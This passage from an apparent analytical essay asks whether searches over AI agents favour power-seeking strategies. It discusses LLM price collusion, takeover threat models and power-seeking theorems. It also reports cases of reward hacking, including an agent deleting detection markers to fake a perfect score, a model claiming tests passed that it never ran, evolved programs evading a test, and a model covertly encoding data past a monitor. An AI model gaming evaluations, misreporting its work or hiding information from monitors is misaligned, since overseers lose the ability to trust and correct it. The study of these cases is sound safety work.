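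This evidence doesn't show that the agents intended to collude. An agent that avoids a price cut because its competitor might respond is still pursuing its own profit. It has predicted a reaction and represented its own half of a collusive strategy, but it needn't aim to raise both firms' profits. It could, however, have that aim without writing it down. The profit-focused agents kept prices high while hardly ever mentioning price wars.

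Asking the model directly isn't a reliable test either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. A merchant could accept this answer in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, extended this kind of reasoning to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, AI systems gradually take over the management of companies. The companies that automate most grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another instead of with firms run by people. Critch calls the result a production web. Each company tries to maximise production, and none aims to harm anyone, but together they become too fast and complex for people to control. They eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland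 and drinking water.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues whichever agents carry it out. If one company's board slows down, competitors take over its business and the outcome stays the same. The story is an argument about what could happen. It assumes that companies that hold back lose badly to competitors, that governments can't impose restraint on everyone, and that people don't recognise the danger in time to act.

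Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of the essay that the story looks largely like a failure to align the individual systems. In his view, systems that served their owners would warn them about the danger and help them agree on limits, rather than keep producing until the owners had nothing to drink. Critch could answer that each owner may want limits and still be unable to accept them alone. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether good AI advisers would make it easy enough for owners to agree in time.

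The pricing experiments support one step in Critch's argument, that agents can serve their owners while harming other people. They don't support the larger claim that nobody could stop the process, because a regulator in the simulated market could have imposed a price limit at any time.

### Which objective is missing?

"No component holds the objective" can mean that nothing in the system has a goal, or that nothing in it aims at the collective result. Very few of these cases meet the first condition.

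| Case | What the components hold | What they need not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian's random travellers | No rule for choosing the right road | Where the petrol is |
| Firms with routines | Their own standard of acceptable profit | The routines that come to dominate the industry |
| Novelty search | A measure of difference and a record of behaviour | The route through the maze |
| Q-learning sellers | Estimates of their own future profit | The aim of high joint profit |
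| Language-model sellers | Instructions to maximise their own profit, and sometimes forecasts of a price war | The aim of high joint profit |
| Critch's companies | Their own production targets | The aim of taking control from people |

Only the random travellers fully meet the first condition, and even they must want to keep travelling. In the other cases, the components lack only an objective for the collective result. That claim is most secure for the Q-learning sellers, whose tables have no place to store such an aim. It is much less secure for language models, which can represent joint profit without being asked to. The same difficulty applies to Shen and colleagues' AI organisations, whose agents had narrow jobs but could recognise what the whole team was doing.

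## Does selection by results favour strategies that gain power?

A search or a market can spread a strategy that no component aims at, but that strategy may have nothing to do with power. The searches described earlier mostly spread better file editors and format checks. To expect selection to favour strategies that gain power, we need a reason why they should win more often than others. Researchers have offered two reasons: power helps with most goals, and most plans that achieve something very difficult involve gaining it.

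### Counting goals in Pac-Man

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best way to pursue most goals is to stay active and keep options open. Their proof applied only to agents that pursue their goals perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to much cruder ways of making decisions, including some that involve no planning.

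Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose that either a ghost kills the player at once, or he survives and eats a cherry or an apple. A goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals.

| Goal | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal that favours death | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| Same, with ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
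| Same, with ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Second goal that favours death | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| Same, with ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| Same, with ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Only two of the six goals make death the best outcome, and swapping values turns each of those into two goals that favour survival. More goals favour survival because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, regardless of whether death is bad.

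A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its goal in this way can redirect what it does. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. Let θ be the procedure's setting, which is usually its goal, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that it brings about an outcome in A with that setting. The procedure favours whichever set has the higher probability. It is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every setting with which it favours A, there are n rearrangements of that setting with which it favours B. The procedure must be able to have all of these rearranged settings, and no two may be the same, even if they come from different original settings.

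The theorem is that an n-fold retargetable procedure favours B under at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting as it favours A. In symbols,

#{θ′ : p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ : p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)}

where θ′ runs through all the rearrangements of θ and # means "the number of". The proof is a count. Each setting that favours A supplies n settings that favour B, and none of them gets counted twice. In Pac-Man n is 2, and four goals favour survival against two that favour death.

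Turner and Tadepalli describe heading for the larger set of outcomes as seeking power, because a player has options only while alive.

### From perfect choice to best of k

The theorem covers many procedures because it applies whenever a procedure's choice depends only on the values of the outcomes and the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. A player who always picks the worst outcome for his goal also survives under four of the six goals. A player who ignores his goal and picks an outcome at random has a two-thirds chance of surviving under each of the six. A procedure that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing its goal doesn't affect it.

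Learning by trial and error also qualifies. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, records the reward from each and ends up choosing the one with the best record. Turner and Tadepalli apply one to the opening move of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible moves. Given enough trials, the algorithm will almost certainly have tried all five. If it favours moving down, swapping the reward for that move with the reward for any other then makes it favour the other move. Because there are four other moves, the algorithm is four-fold retargetable, and at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to favour one of them as lead it to favour moving down.

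The case most like a search over agents is in the paper's appendix, where the procedure draws k options at random, with equal chances, and keeps the best. Suppose k is 2 in the Pac-Man example, and the same outcome can be drawn twice. If death is the most valued outcome, the procedure chooses it whenever it is drawn at least once, which has probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The probability falls to 3/9 if death ranks second and 1/9 if it ranks last. Death is therefore more likely than survival only under the two goals that rank it first, which are also the only goals under which a perfect chooser would pick it.

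This supports the selection view, because drawing options and keeping the best requires no planner. Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. In a search over agents, the tendency towards power could likewise be a property of the search, even if none of the agents it produces wants power.

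However, the best-of-k result assumes that every option is equally likely to come up. A language model is much more likely to write some compositions than others, and a search with an archive changes those chances as it runs. The result therefore doesn't apply to Meta Agent Search or the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The theorem's prediction also depends on what one counts. In the trading firm, only 1 composition in 4,096 contains the three policies that corner the market. If we rearrange the scores among all the compositions, at least 4,095 times as many arrangements favour avoiding the corner as favour it, so the theorem predicts a tendency away from power. Turner and Tadepalli point out a similar reversal in Montezuma's Revenge. If every opening move except one were fatal, counting moves would predict a tendency to die, while counting the situations the player could reach later would predict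 a tendency to stay alive.

The theorem would imply a tendency to corner the market only if we counted the options a firm gains by controlling the supply, such as choosing which factories to serve and which rivals to cut off. The evaluator scores only the closing cash, so having those options doesn't raise the score. The search finds this strategy because it makes money, and the theorem isn't needed to explain that.

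### A tendency that depends on ability

The theorem also requires that changing the rewards can redirect the procedure to other outcomes, and weak procedures fail this condition. Montezuma's Revenge has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so a player who could bring about any screen would leave the room under most goals. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave, whatever reward it gets for collecting items. Swapping rewards can't redirect it to the other rooms, so it shows no tendency to go there.

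Turner and Tadepalli compare it with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and the extra rooms contain a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the player can stay in the first room. If the values are swapped, he has to leave to get the sword, so this algorithm is retargetable. Go-Explore, which explores much better, should be even more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms in general to be easier to redirect, and therefore more inclined towards outcomes that require power. On this account, the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they couldn't carry out such long sequences of actions, and their harmlessness was weak evidence about their goals. Turner and Tadepalli call the extension of their argument to advanced real-world agents speculation.

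A search over agents can fail the condition in two ways. The generator may never write an exclusive contract, or the agent that handles contracts may not be able to get suppliers to sign one. A search that has never produced a power-relevant strategy may therefore produce one after its owner upgrades the language model, even though the evaluator and the menus haven't changed.

### Permuted goals and chosen goals

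The philosopher David Thorstad is the main critic of these theorems. He disputes the claim that AI agents will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than the claim that a search might corner a market. Some of his objections matter less for the weaker claim, but one undermines the count itself.

Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. A count of rearranged goals gives the same weight to a goal its designers chose carefully and a scrambled version of it. For example, someone might be able to help an old lady across the road, insult her, rob her or murder her. Most rearrangements of decent values would favour one of the three harmful options, but that is no reason to think a decent person will probably harm her. Adding more ways to harm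 her would change the count without making harm more likely.

In Pac-Man too, we can't get the probability of survival from the number of goals that favour it unless we know how likely each goal is. If designers choose each of the six goals equally often, the player survives two times in three. If nine times in ten they choose one of the two goals that favour death, he survives one time in ten, although four of the six goals still favour survival. In its model of training, Redwood Research similarly accounts for both how likely a pattern of thought was beforehand and whether selection favours it.

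Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses an example called Dreamland to illustrate the weakness of counting. In the 2021 proof, shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave, so few goals favour it. Suppose designers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states from which the agent can never return and where it can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, most rearranged goals now favour going in. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that its many states are much alike. In that case, the agent judges states by what they are like rather than by how many there are, so we can't predict its behaviour by counting.

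Keeping options open is also different from taking power from others. An agent in a good position to achieve its goals has power in the theorem's sense, even if its only goal is to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad finds no detailed argument for this. Disempowering people could even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

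The best reply is based on the goals that people choose rather than on the count. The owner of the trading firm chose cash. Companies choose profit or market share, and political campaigns choose votes. Control over suppliers, rivals or rules often helps with these goals, so designers' choices could make power-relevant strategies more common than the count suggests. Dreamland doesn't affect this argument, because a search that keeps the firm with the most cash would never select a harmless state in which the firm earns nothing, even if there were a thousand such states.

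This reply applies less widely than the theorem, because someone has to show for each score that having power raises it by more than pursuing power lowers it. That would not be true of accuracy on mathematics problems. The reply also doesn't establish the claim that Thorstad disputes, since a firm that controls the supply of one chemical is very far from controlling humanity.

Thorstad also argues that advanced agents may understand morality well enough to reject harmful means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he reports that GPT-4o, told only to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. Such a refusal is weak evidence of how a model would act, since GPT-4 also denied that it would lead a seller into collusion. Moral understanding protects people only if some component sees the harm and can stop it. An evaluator that compares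 bank balances can't object to anything. The firm's agents could object, but each sees only its own part of the market corner, and in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, other agents sometimes cut off those that raised concerns. If objections cost the firm money, the search would tend to keep firms whose agents don't object.

### Plans drawn at random

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger bases his argument on the range of possible plans rather than possible goals. He thinks the danger comes from the plans themselves, whatever kind of agent carries them out, so his argument would apply to a search without a planner.

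He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, with the odds depending on length. We know only that the plan would achieve something beyond present human ability, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at something so hard usually requires developing knowledge and technology that could do many other things. It is also more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and removing threats, and people both use resources and pose a threat.

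The argument relies on two numbers, which it doesn't estimate. One is how common dangerous plans are before we know whether they succeed. The other is how much more often they succeed than other plans. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger given success = odds of danger beforehand × (success rate of dangerous plans / success rate of other plans)

In the trading firm example, the danger is that a firm corners the market. If the generator draws policies at random, the odds of this are 1 to 4,095 before selection. Suppose the owner sets a cash target that half of the cornering firms and 1 in 1,000 of the other firms reach. Cornering firms are then 500 times as likely as the others to reach it, and about 11 percent of the successful firms have cornered the market. If the owner sets a higher target that half of the cornering firms still reach, but only 1 in 100,000 of the others do, the ratio is 50,000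 and the share rises to about 92 percent.

Bensinger's point about ambitious goals holds in this example, because a harder target raised the share of corners even though the generator wrote them just as often. A search that keeps only its best candidate in effect sets the hardest target it can meet. The danger comes from the difference in success rates, which depends on the task. One commenter in the online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that plans would mostly be lethal if all we know about them is that they succeed. If harmless plans reached the target just as often, knowing that a plan succeeded would not change how likely it is to be dangerous.

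The stronger objection is that real plan generators don't draw plans at random. Quintin Pope, another participant in the discussion, argued that any process that generates plans or trains a network can be described as random sampling with some set of starting odds. Reaching a conclusion about danger requires stating what those odds are and how they differ from those of human thinking. Other commenters added that language models learn from human writing, so their plans should resemble human plans more than random ones.

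In the trading firm, the share of corners among successful firms depends heavily on the generator. With the ambitious target and the same success rates, that share ranges from 16 to 99.9 percent across random draws and the two language models considered earlier.

| What writes the compositions | Share that corner the market | Share among firms that reach the ambitious target |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 1 in 4,096 | 92% |
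| Model that rarely writes exclusive contracts | 1 in 256,000 | 16% |
| Model that finds each policy sensible | 1 in 64 | 99.9% |

Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither random plans nor the plans of brilliant humans approximate machine learning well. He claims that current methods are closer to random plans in the ways that matter, since they lack the psychology that all humans share. A defender in the discussion suggested restating the argument as the claim that human plans come from a distribution shaped by biology and culture, and the plans of large networks will come from a different one. This version is more plausible, but a different distribution could be safer or more dangerous.

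Another commenter thought that Pope had focused too much on what training directly produces and too little on how people might combine the products into larger systems. That objection applies well to searches over agents. A model may write each policy much as a person would, as in the last row of the table, but the score determines which combination survives. The combination may therefore not resemble anything a person would have chosen, even if each policy in it is human-like.

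### How long a candidate runs

Whether power raises a score also depends on how long the evaluation runs, since gaining control usually costs money before it earns any. Suppose one composition earns 100 every quarter. Another earns only 80 in each of its first four quarters because it pays suppliers extra for exclusive contracts, but it then controls the market and earns 150 a quarter.

| Quarters before scoring | Steady composition | Composition that gains control |
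|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 320 |
| 5 | 500 | 470 |
| 6 | 600 | 620 |
| 8 | 800 | 920 |

An evaluator that scores these firms after five quarters keeps the steady one, and an evaluator that waits one more quarter keeps the other. In general, if the steady firm earns a per quarter, and its competitor earns b for m quarters and c after that, the competitor is ahead once the number of quarters exceeds

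m(c − b) / (c − a)

which here is 4 × 70 / 50 = 5.6. The formula assumes that b is less than a and that c is greater. Nobody has to want power for the longer horizon to favour it, and the person who picks the horizon may be thinking only about the cost of computing.

The horizon mattered in the same way for M-FOS, which learned extortion because its score covered many games. A year is long enough for the original trading firm to profit from its corner, because it buys in spring and sells in autumn. If the evaluator had used the balance at the end of June, the firm would have scored poorly, because it had spent its cash on chemicals it had not yet sold.

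A short horizon is still an unreliable safeguard. An archive that keeps low scorers could preserve the composition that earns 80, and a later variation might gain control after two quarters instead of four. That version would earn 80 + 80 + 150 + 150 = 460 and beat the steady firm even in a four-quarter test.

The evaluator could also count expected future profit, as investors do when they value a company. Suppose it scores each firm after four quarters by adding the profit so far to the profit forecast for the next four. The steady firm gets 400 + 400 = 800, and the firm that has just gained control gets 320 + 600 = 920. To score firms this way, the evaluator has to predict that control will raise profit, which requires much more information than a bank balance.

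In a live market, a firm also has to survive until the investment pays off. If each firm in the example owes its lenders 90 a quarter, the one earning 80 falls 10 short each quarter and needs 40 in reserve to reach its fifth. Competition would then eliminate poor firms that use the strategy and leave rich ones that do, without any firm having compared the two strategies.

### Strategies that can be tried only once

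All these comparisons assume that a search can run many firms and discard the failures. Some strategies don't allow repeated failures. A company that tries to take over an industry by fraud may be shut down after its first attempt, and a failed coup usually ends its leader's career.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction that helps in thinking about such cases. A selection process can try repeatedly, and only its final choice counts, while a control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can correct its course as it flies, but it can't fly to ten places and then choose the best. Each choice a control process makes affects which choices remain, and full feedback comes too late to use. Selection gradually turns into control as trying each candidate takes more resources. If trying candidates is impossible, the process has to produce one good candidate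 without testing any.

*Control vs Selection*, a short and tentative post that applies the distinction to whole societies, compares two ways of building a house. A builder can draw several blueprints and build only the best, or start building and change the house along the way. The post suggests that civilisation mostly works in the second way. A search for a strategy that can be tried only once has the same two options. It can test candidates in a simulator or proceed by small steps in the real world.

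Demski notes that a search inside a model can do only as well as the model allows, although people eventually judge the result by what happens in reality. The search also tends to find the model's mistakes, as the seekers in hide-and-seek did when they learned to ride boxes. Suppose 1 candidate strategy in 10,000 would take control of a market, and the simulator approves all of these but also 1 in 1,000 of the rest. For each strategy that works, it then approves about ten that don't, so a strategy chosen at random from those it approves has only about a 9 percent chance of working. If failed attempts did little harm, the owner could try all eleven. With only one attempt, a 50 percent chance of success would require the simulator to approve no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the strategies that don't work.

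A search for such a strategy therefore needs an extremely accurate simulator, or something that can correct the simulator's mistakes. The hidden-planner view is strongest here, because a simulator that accurate must contain a lot of information about how suppliers, regulators and rivals react. Someone also has to decide to carry out the winning strategy, or build a system that carries it out automatically.

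### Small steps that each pay

Without a simulator, the search can find a strategy only if the strategy can be built one step at a time. Each step must produce a net gain within the evaluation period, and the firm must be able to continue after a bad step. The search can then reach the strategy without any prediction of where the steps lead.

Suppose an exclusive contract with any of the twelve suppliers costs the trading firm 5 a quarter. In one market, each contract weakens the rivals a little and brings in an extra 8. Every contract adds 3 to the firm's profit, so a search that changes one thing at a time and keeps the changes that raise profit will end with all twelve contracts and a gain of 36. In another market, the contracts bring in nothing until the firm has ten, and then they bring in 120 in total. Ten contracts would yield a profit of 70, almost twice the gain in the first market.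 But the first contract loses 5, so the search rejects it and never reaches ten.

A search in a simulator could cross this gap by keeping unprofitable firms in its archive. A real firm would have to lose 5 a quarter with one contract and 45 a quarter with nine, without evidence that a tenth would be different. If it continued because a language model had predicted the effect of ten contracts, the model would have planned the strategy.

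So without a simulator or a planner, gradual strategies are the most likely to arise. A lender can refinance one more customer at a time, as in a proposal one of Shen and colleagues' teams wrote for a bank, and earn a little more from each. A drug company can extend one patent, see the profit and extend the next. A firm can raise its prices slightly and keep the rise if its rivals follow. A platform can make it a little harder each month for customers to leave. In each case the early steps are profitable before the firm has much power, and the power accumulates as a by-product.

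Selection by results is poorly suited to finding strategies that bring little benefit until they reach a threshold. Someone who holds 40 percent of a company's voting shares may have spent a great deal and still be unable to dictate anything. A coup, a large fraud or an attack on a rival's computers also brings little benefit when half finished, and a failed attempt invites punishment. If a system produced such a strategy at the first attempt, that would be strong evidence that something in it had planned the strategy, remembered it or tested it in a good simulator.

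A strategy that each actor can try only once may still be tried many times by different actors. One firm may get a single chance to corner its market, but a thousand firms in different markets can each try, and others can copy the one that succeeds. People have also attempted coups and frauds for centuries, and language models are trained on accounts of many of the results. Selection could therefore find even an all-or-nothing strategy if many actors attempt it separately and the successful methods spread. This doesn't work for a strategy whose first attempt changes the situation for everyone, such as one that would give its user control of all the markets at once.

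## Does inspecting the evaluator show what the search will find?

If the objective is in the evaluator, an owner can read the evaluator to learn what the search will favour. For the trading firm, a few seconds of reading shows that the search favours whatever leaves the most cash. But the owner wants to know what kind of firm that will be, which the evaluator may not show. Several searches have surprised their builders, even though the builders had written or chosen the evaluator themselves.

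### Errors in the score

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, to try to repair a fault in those agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was working from a very long text, it sometimes invented a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one log it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains that such logs became part of what the agent read next, so it later treated its code as having passed.

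To measure the fault, the researchers had each agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent earned one point per task for a log without imitations, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three programming tasks.

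Two agents stood out after 150 iterations. One scored 1.67 and had reduced the fault. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the fault was still there. Its code had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the evaluator had nothing to detect. A search that kept only its top scorer would have kept this agent and discarded the one that reduced the fault.

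An auditor could have found the weakness by reading the evaluator, but only if they also knew what the candidates could change. The score relied on markers that the candidates wrote using code they could edit. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the candidates and still got this result, though such cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

The researchers found the cheat through the archive, which records each agent's parent and every change to its code. Sakana AI credits this record with letting them catch it quickly. They had only two changes to read, and one of them removed the markers. Reading changes one at a time is a good way to find sabotage that happens in a single change. A similar record would help much less with the trading firm, because the corner depends on three policies together. The change that completes the corner might be a switch to matching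 rivals' prices, which looks harmless on its own.

Builders can also miss errors in evaluators they know well. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, describes another Sakana search, this one for faster programs to run on graphics chips. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but an outside user examined some of the programs and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

An evaluator is even harder to inspect when it is a neural network. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues describe a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, which developers can use to find weaknesses before attackers do. The search kept the best prompt of each of many types, as HyEvo's grid does, an approach called quality-diversity search. A classifier scored each prompt by estimating the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary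 text that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the archive. An auditor could have read every parameter in the classifier without learning which inputs would mislead it.

The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers. One of them, Mikayel Samvelyan, reports that it resisted this kind of cheating better, possibly because it only has to decide whether a strange answer is worse than another one instead of scoring it on an absolute scale. Dharna and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, and the new judge can still be wrong.

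In a related case, one model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments listing skills the puzzles did not require, and the second model copied these into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. In both cases, researchers repaired the evaluator after the search had revealed its flaw.

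### Properties that the score leaves out

In each of these cases the score rose but the thing it was supposed to measure didn't improve, so a better measurement would have solved the problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the measurement was fine. The paper studies misevolution, meaning harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself, and one of its experiments was a search over workflows.

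The search, AFlow, began with a workflow that answered a programming question with one call to the model Qwen2.5-72B. It then revised the workflow for 20 iterations, scoring each version by how well it solved ordinary programming tasks. Shao and colleagues tested the best version on requests for harmful code, which the search had not used. They ran a similar test on a coding agent that used a different model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and learned by saving strategies from past tasks in memory. The last column of the table shows the results after they added a short written caution to the evolved system.

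| What evolved | Measure | Before | After | After adding a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The evolved workflow looked innocuous. It made three separate attempts at a question and combined them into one answer in a final step. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to select the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. A rough calculation supports this. If one attempt refuses 36.3 percent of requests, three independent attempts would all refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 percent. The workflow's measured refusal rate was 5.6 percent, close to what we would expect if the final step almost never chose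 a refusal when it had an alternative. The match may be partly luck, since attempts at the same request tend to agree and so are not fully independent.

The model's weights never changed, and nobody had asked for a less cautious system. The search kept the workflow because making several attempts produces better programs, so a more accurate test of programming would have selected it too. But Shao and colleagues tested only one evolved workflow, on one model that was already willing to answer most harmful requests, and they did not compare it with workflows chosen at random. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often a search for performance makes a system less cautious.

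In a physical example from *AI Finds A Way*, researchers trained a neural network to hold the hot gas in a fusion reactor steady. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to use the strategy again. The reward measured the gas correctly but did not measure wear on the equipment. The team removed those coils from the network's options and successfully trained it again. The owner of the trading firm could similarly remove exclusive contracts from the menu, but only after noticing what the contracts did.

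Whether a score is wrong or just incomplete can depend on what its owner wanted it to measure. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered which actions had earned high ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The rating was a bad measure of good service, but it may have been an accurate measure of customers' satisfaction that left out the money the company spent on refunds.

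The corner is a clearer case of an incomplete score, because the firm's cash is real and the evaluator measures it correctly. An auditor can see that the score omits the suppliers' freedom to sell to others, but it also omits staff turnover, river pollution and many other things. Inspecting the evaluator doesn't show which of these the search will change, or in which direction. Leaving refusals out of a score, for example, doesn't by itself reward reducing them. Refusals fell in the workflow experiment because of how the final step combined the attempts, and that step was part of the candidate rather than the evaluator.

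### A second agent that looks for cheating

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to catch cheating automatically. Coding agents write programs, and an evaluator scores them. A separate agent reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If it finds an exploit, the search can't use that program as a parent, so the exploit doesn't spread.

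The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The checking agent always ran on the cheaper of two models. In some versions, the agents that wrote the programs could also consult a database of earlier attempts. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version twice with 40 million tokens.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Programs flagged as cheating | Best valid score with the checker | Best valid score without it |
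|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The stronger model cheated more. The difference probably isn't due to a small sample, because without the database the weaker model wrote about 100 programs per run, and about eight would have been flagged at the stronger model's rate. This is worrying for anyone who hopes better models will make the evaluator more trustworthy. But the evidence comes from two models and one task, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the checker missed cheating or flagged a program that didn't cheat.

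They conclude that the checker improved the search for the stronger model, but their table doesn't support this. The best valid score was never higher with the checker than without it. For the versions without a checker, they discarded every score above 3. This rule discards no valid scores, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The stronger model's unchecked programs returned scores above ten billion, which were easy to reject.

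A checker would be more useful where there is no such limit, or where a cheat adds only a little to the score. It would not fix an incomplete score. A checker that tested whether the evolved workflow really solved programming tasks, or whether the cornering firm really earned its cash, would be correct to approve both. A checker could also be told to look for harm, but in SocioHack the model that reviewed its own plans missed most of the loopholes.

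### Adding safety to the score, and testing the whole

Adding missing properties to an evaluator's score has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improving systems could become safer if the evaluation included properties such as transparency. Their own attempt to score a safety property, the honest use of tools, produced one partial fix and one faked perfect score. When Kumar and colleagues penalised theft and attacks, the evolved rules avoided both, but heavier penalties in SocioHack had little effect.

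For the trading firm, the owner could subtract a penalty for each supplier under exclusive contract. Suppose the corner ties up eleven suppliers and adds 440 to the closing cash. The penalty must exceed 40 per supplier to make the corner unprofitable. But another firm might buy each supplier's entire output in advance without any exclusive terms. Its rivals would be just as short of goods, and it would incur no penalty. To penalise this as well, the owner would have to measure what rivals can still buy. Each correction requires someone to understand another way of gaining control and write it into the evaluator, so the evaluator improves as a measure of power only as fast as people recognise the ways to gain it.

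Adding a caution to a prompt takes less work than changing the score, but in experiments by Shao and colleagues it restored only some of the lost refusals. In the workflow, a caution added to the step that combined the attempts restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. For memory, a caution telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently restored slightly more, about 28 percent.

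Testing the whole composition is better supported, because it can detect changes that tests of the individual members would miss. The evolved workflow used the same model the search had started with, so retesting the model alone would not have revealed any change. Shen and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents also supports testing the whole. Regular retesting matters too, because the customer service agent looked stable at round 50 but had become unsafe by round 60.

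Such tests can still miss rare behaviour. If a composition does something harmful in 1 percent of situations, an owner needs about 300 varied tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Using the tests to decide which candidates survive also has a problem: the search can still choose an unsafe composition even if the tests remove most of them. Suppose a search produces 1,000 compositions, of which 100 are unsafe, and a test removes 90 of those, leaving ten unsafe compositions among 910. If those ten have the highest scores, the search will still choose an unsafe one.

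Candidates can also evolve to pass the test. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment with self-copying computer programs, in which researchers tried to prevent faster copying from evolving. They tested each mutant separately and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it ran. An owner can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the final composition. If the owner reruns the search until a composition passes, though, those tests become part of the selection as well.

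### Leaving foresight to an approver

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. This method trains one agent by reinforcement learning and aims to prevent the agent from learning harmful strategies that its overseers can't recognise as harmful.

They are concerned with reward hacking that takes several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but insufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such strategies because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In state s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

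r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ rₖ ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, rₖ is the reward k steps later, γ is the weight on future rewards and E is the average over chance. MONA removes the future rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an approval score. The approver, which can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, estimates how much the action will help later on. It must do so without seeing what the action actually leads to.

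An agent trained this way can still take actions whose benefits come much later, if the approver expects those benefits. But training gives it no incentive to prepare a trick that only a later step can exploit, because the later reward doesn't count towards the earlier action. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a formal model of the agent's incentives. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

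They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs earned high rewards and did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality covertly in its wording, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA it did about as well as it could without that information.
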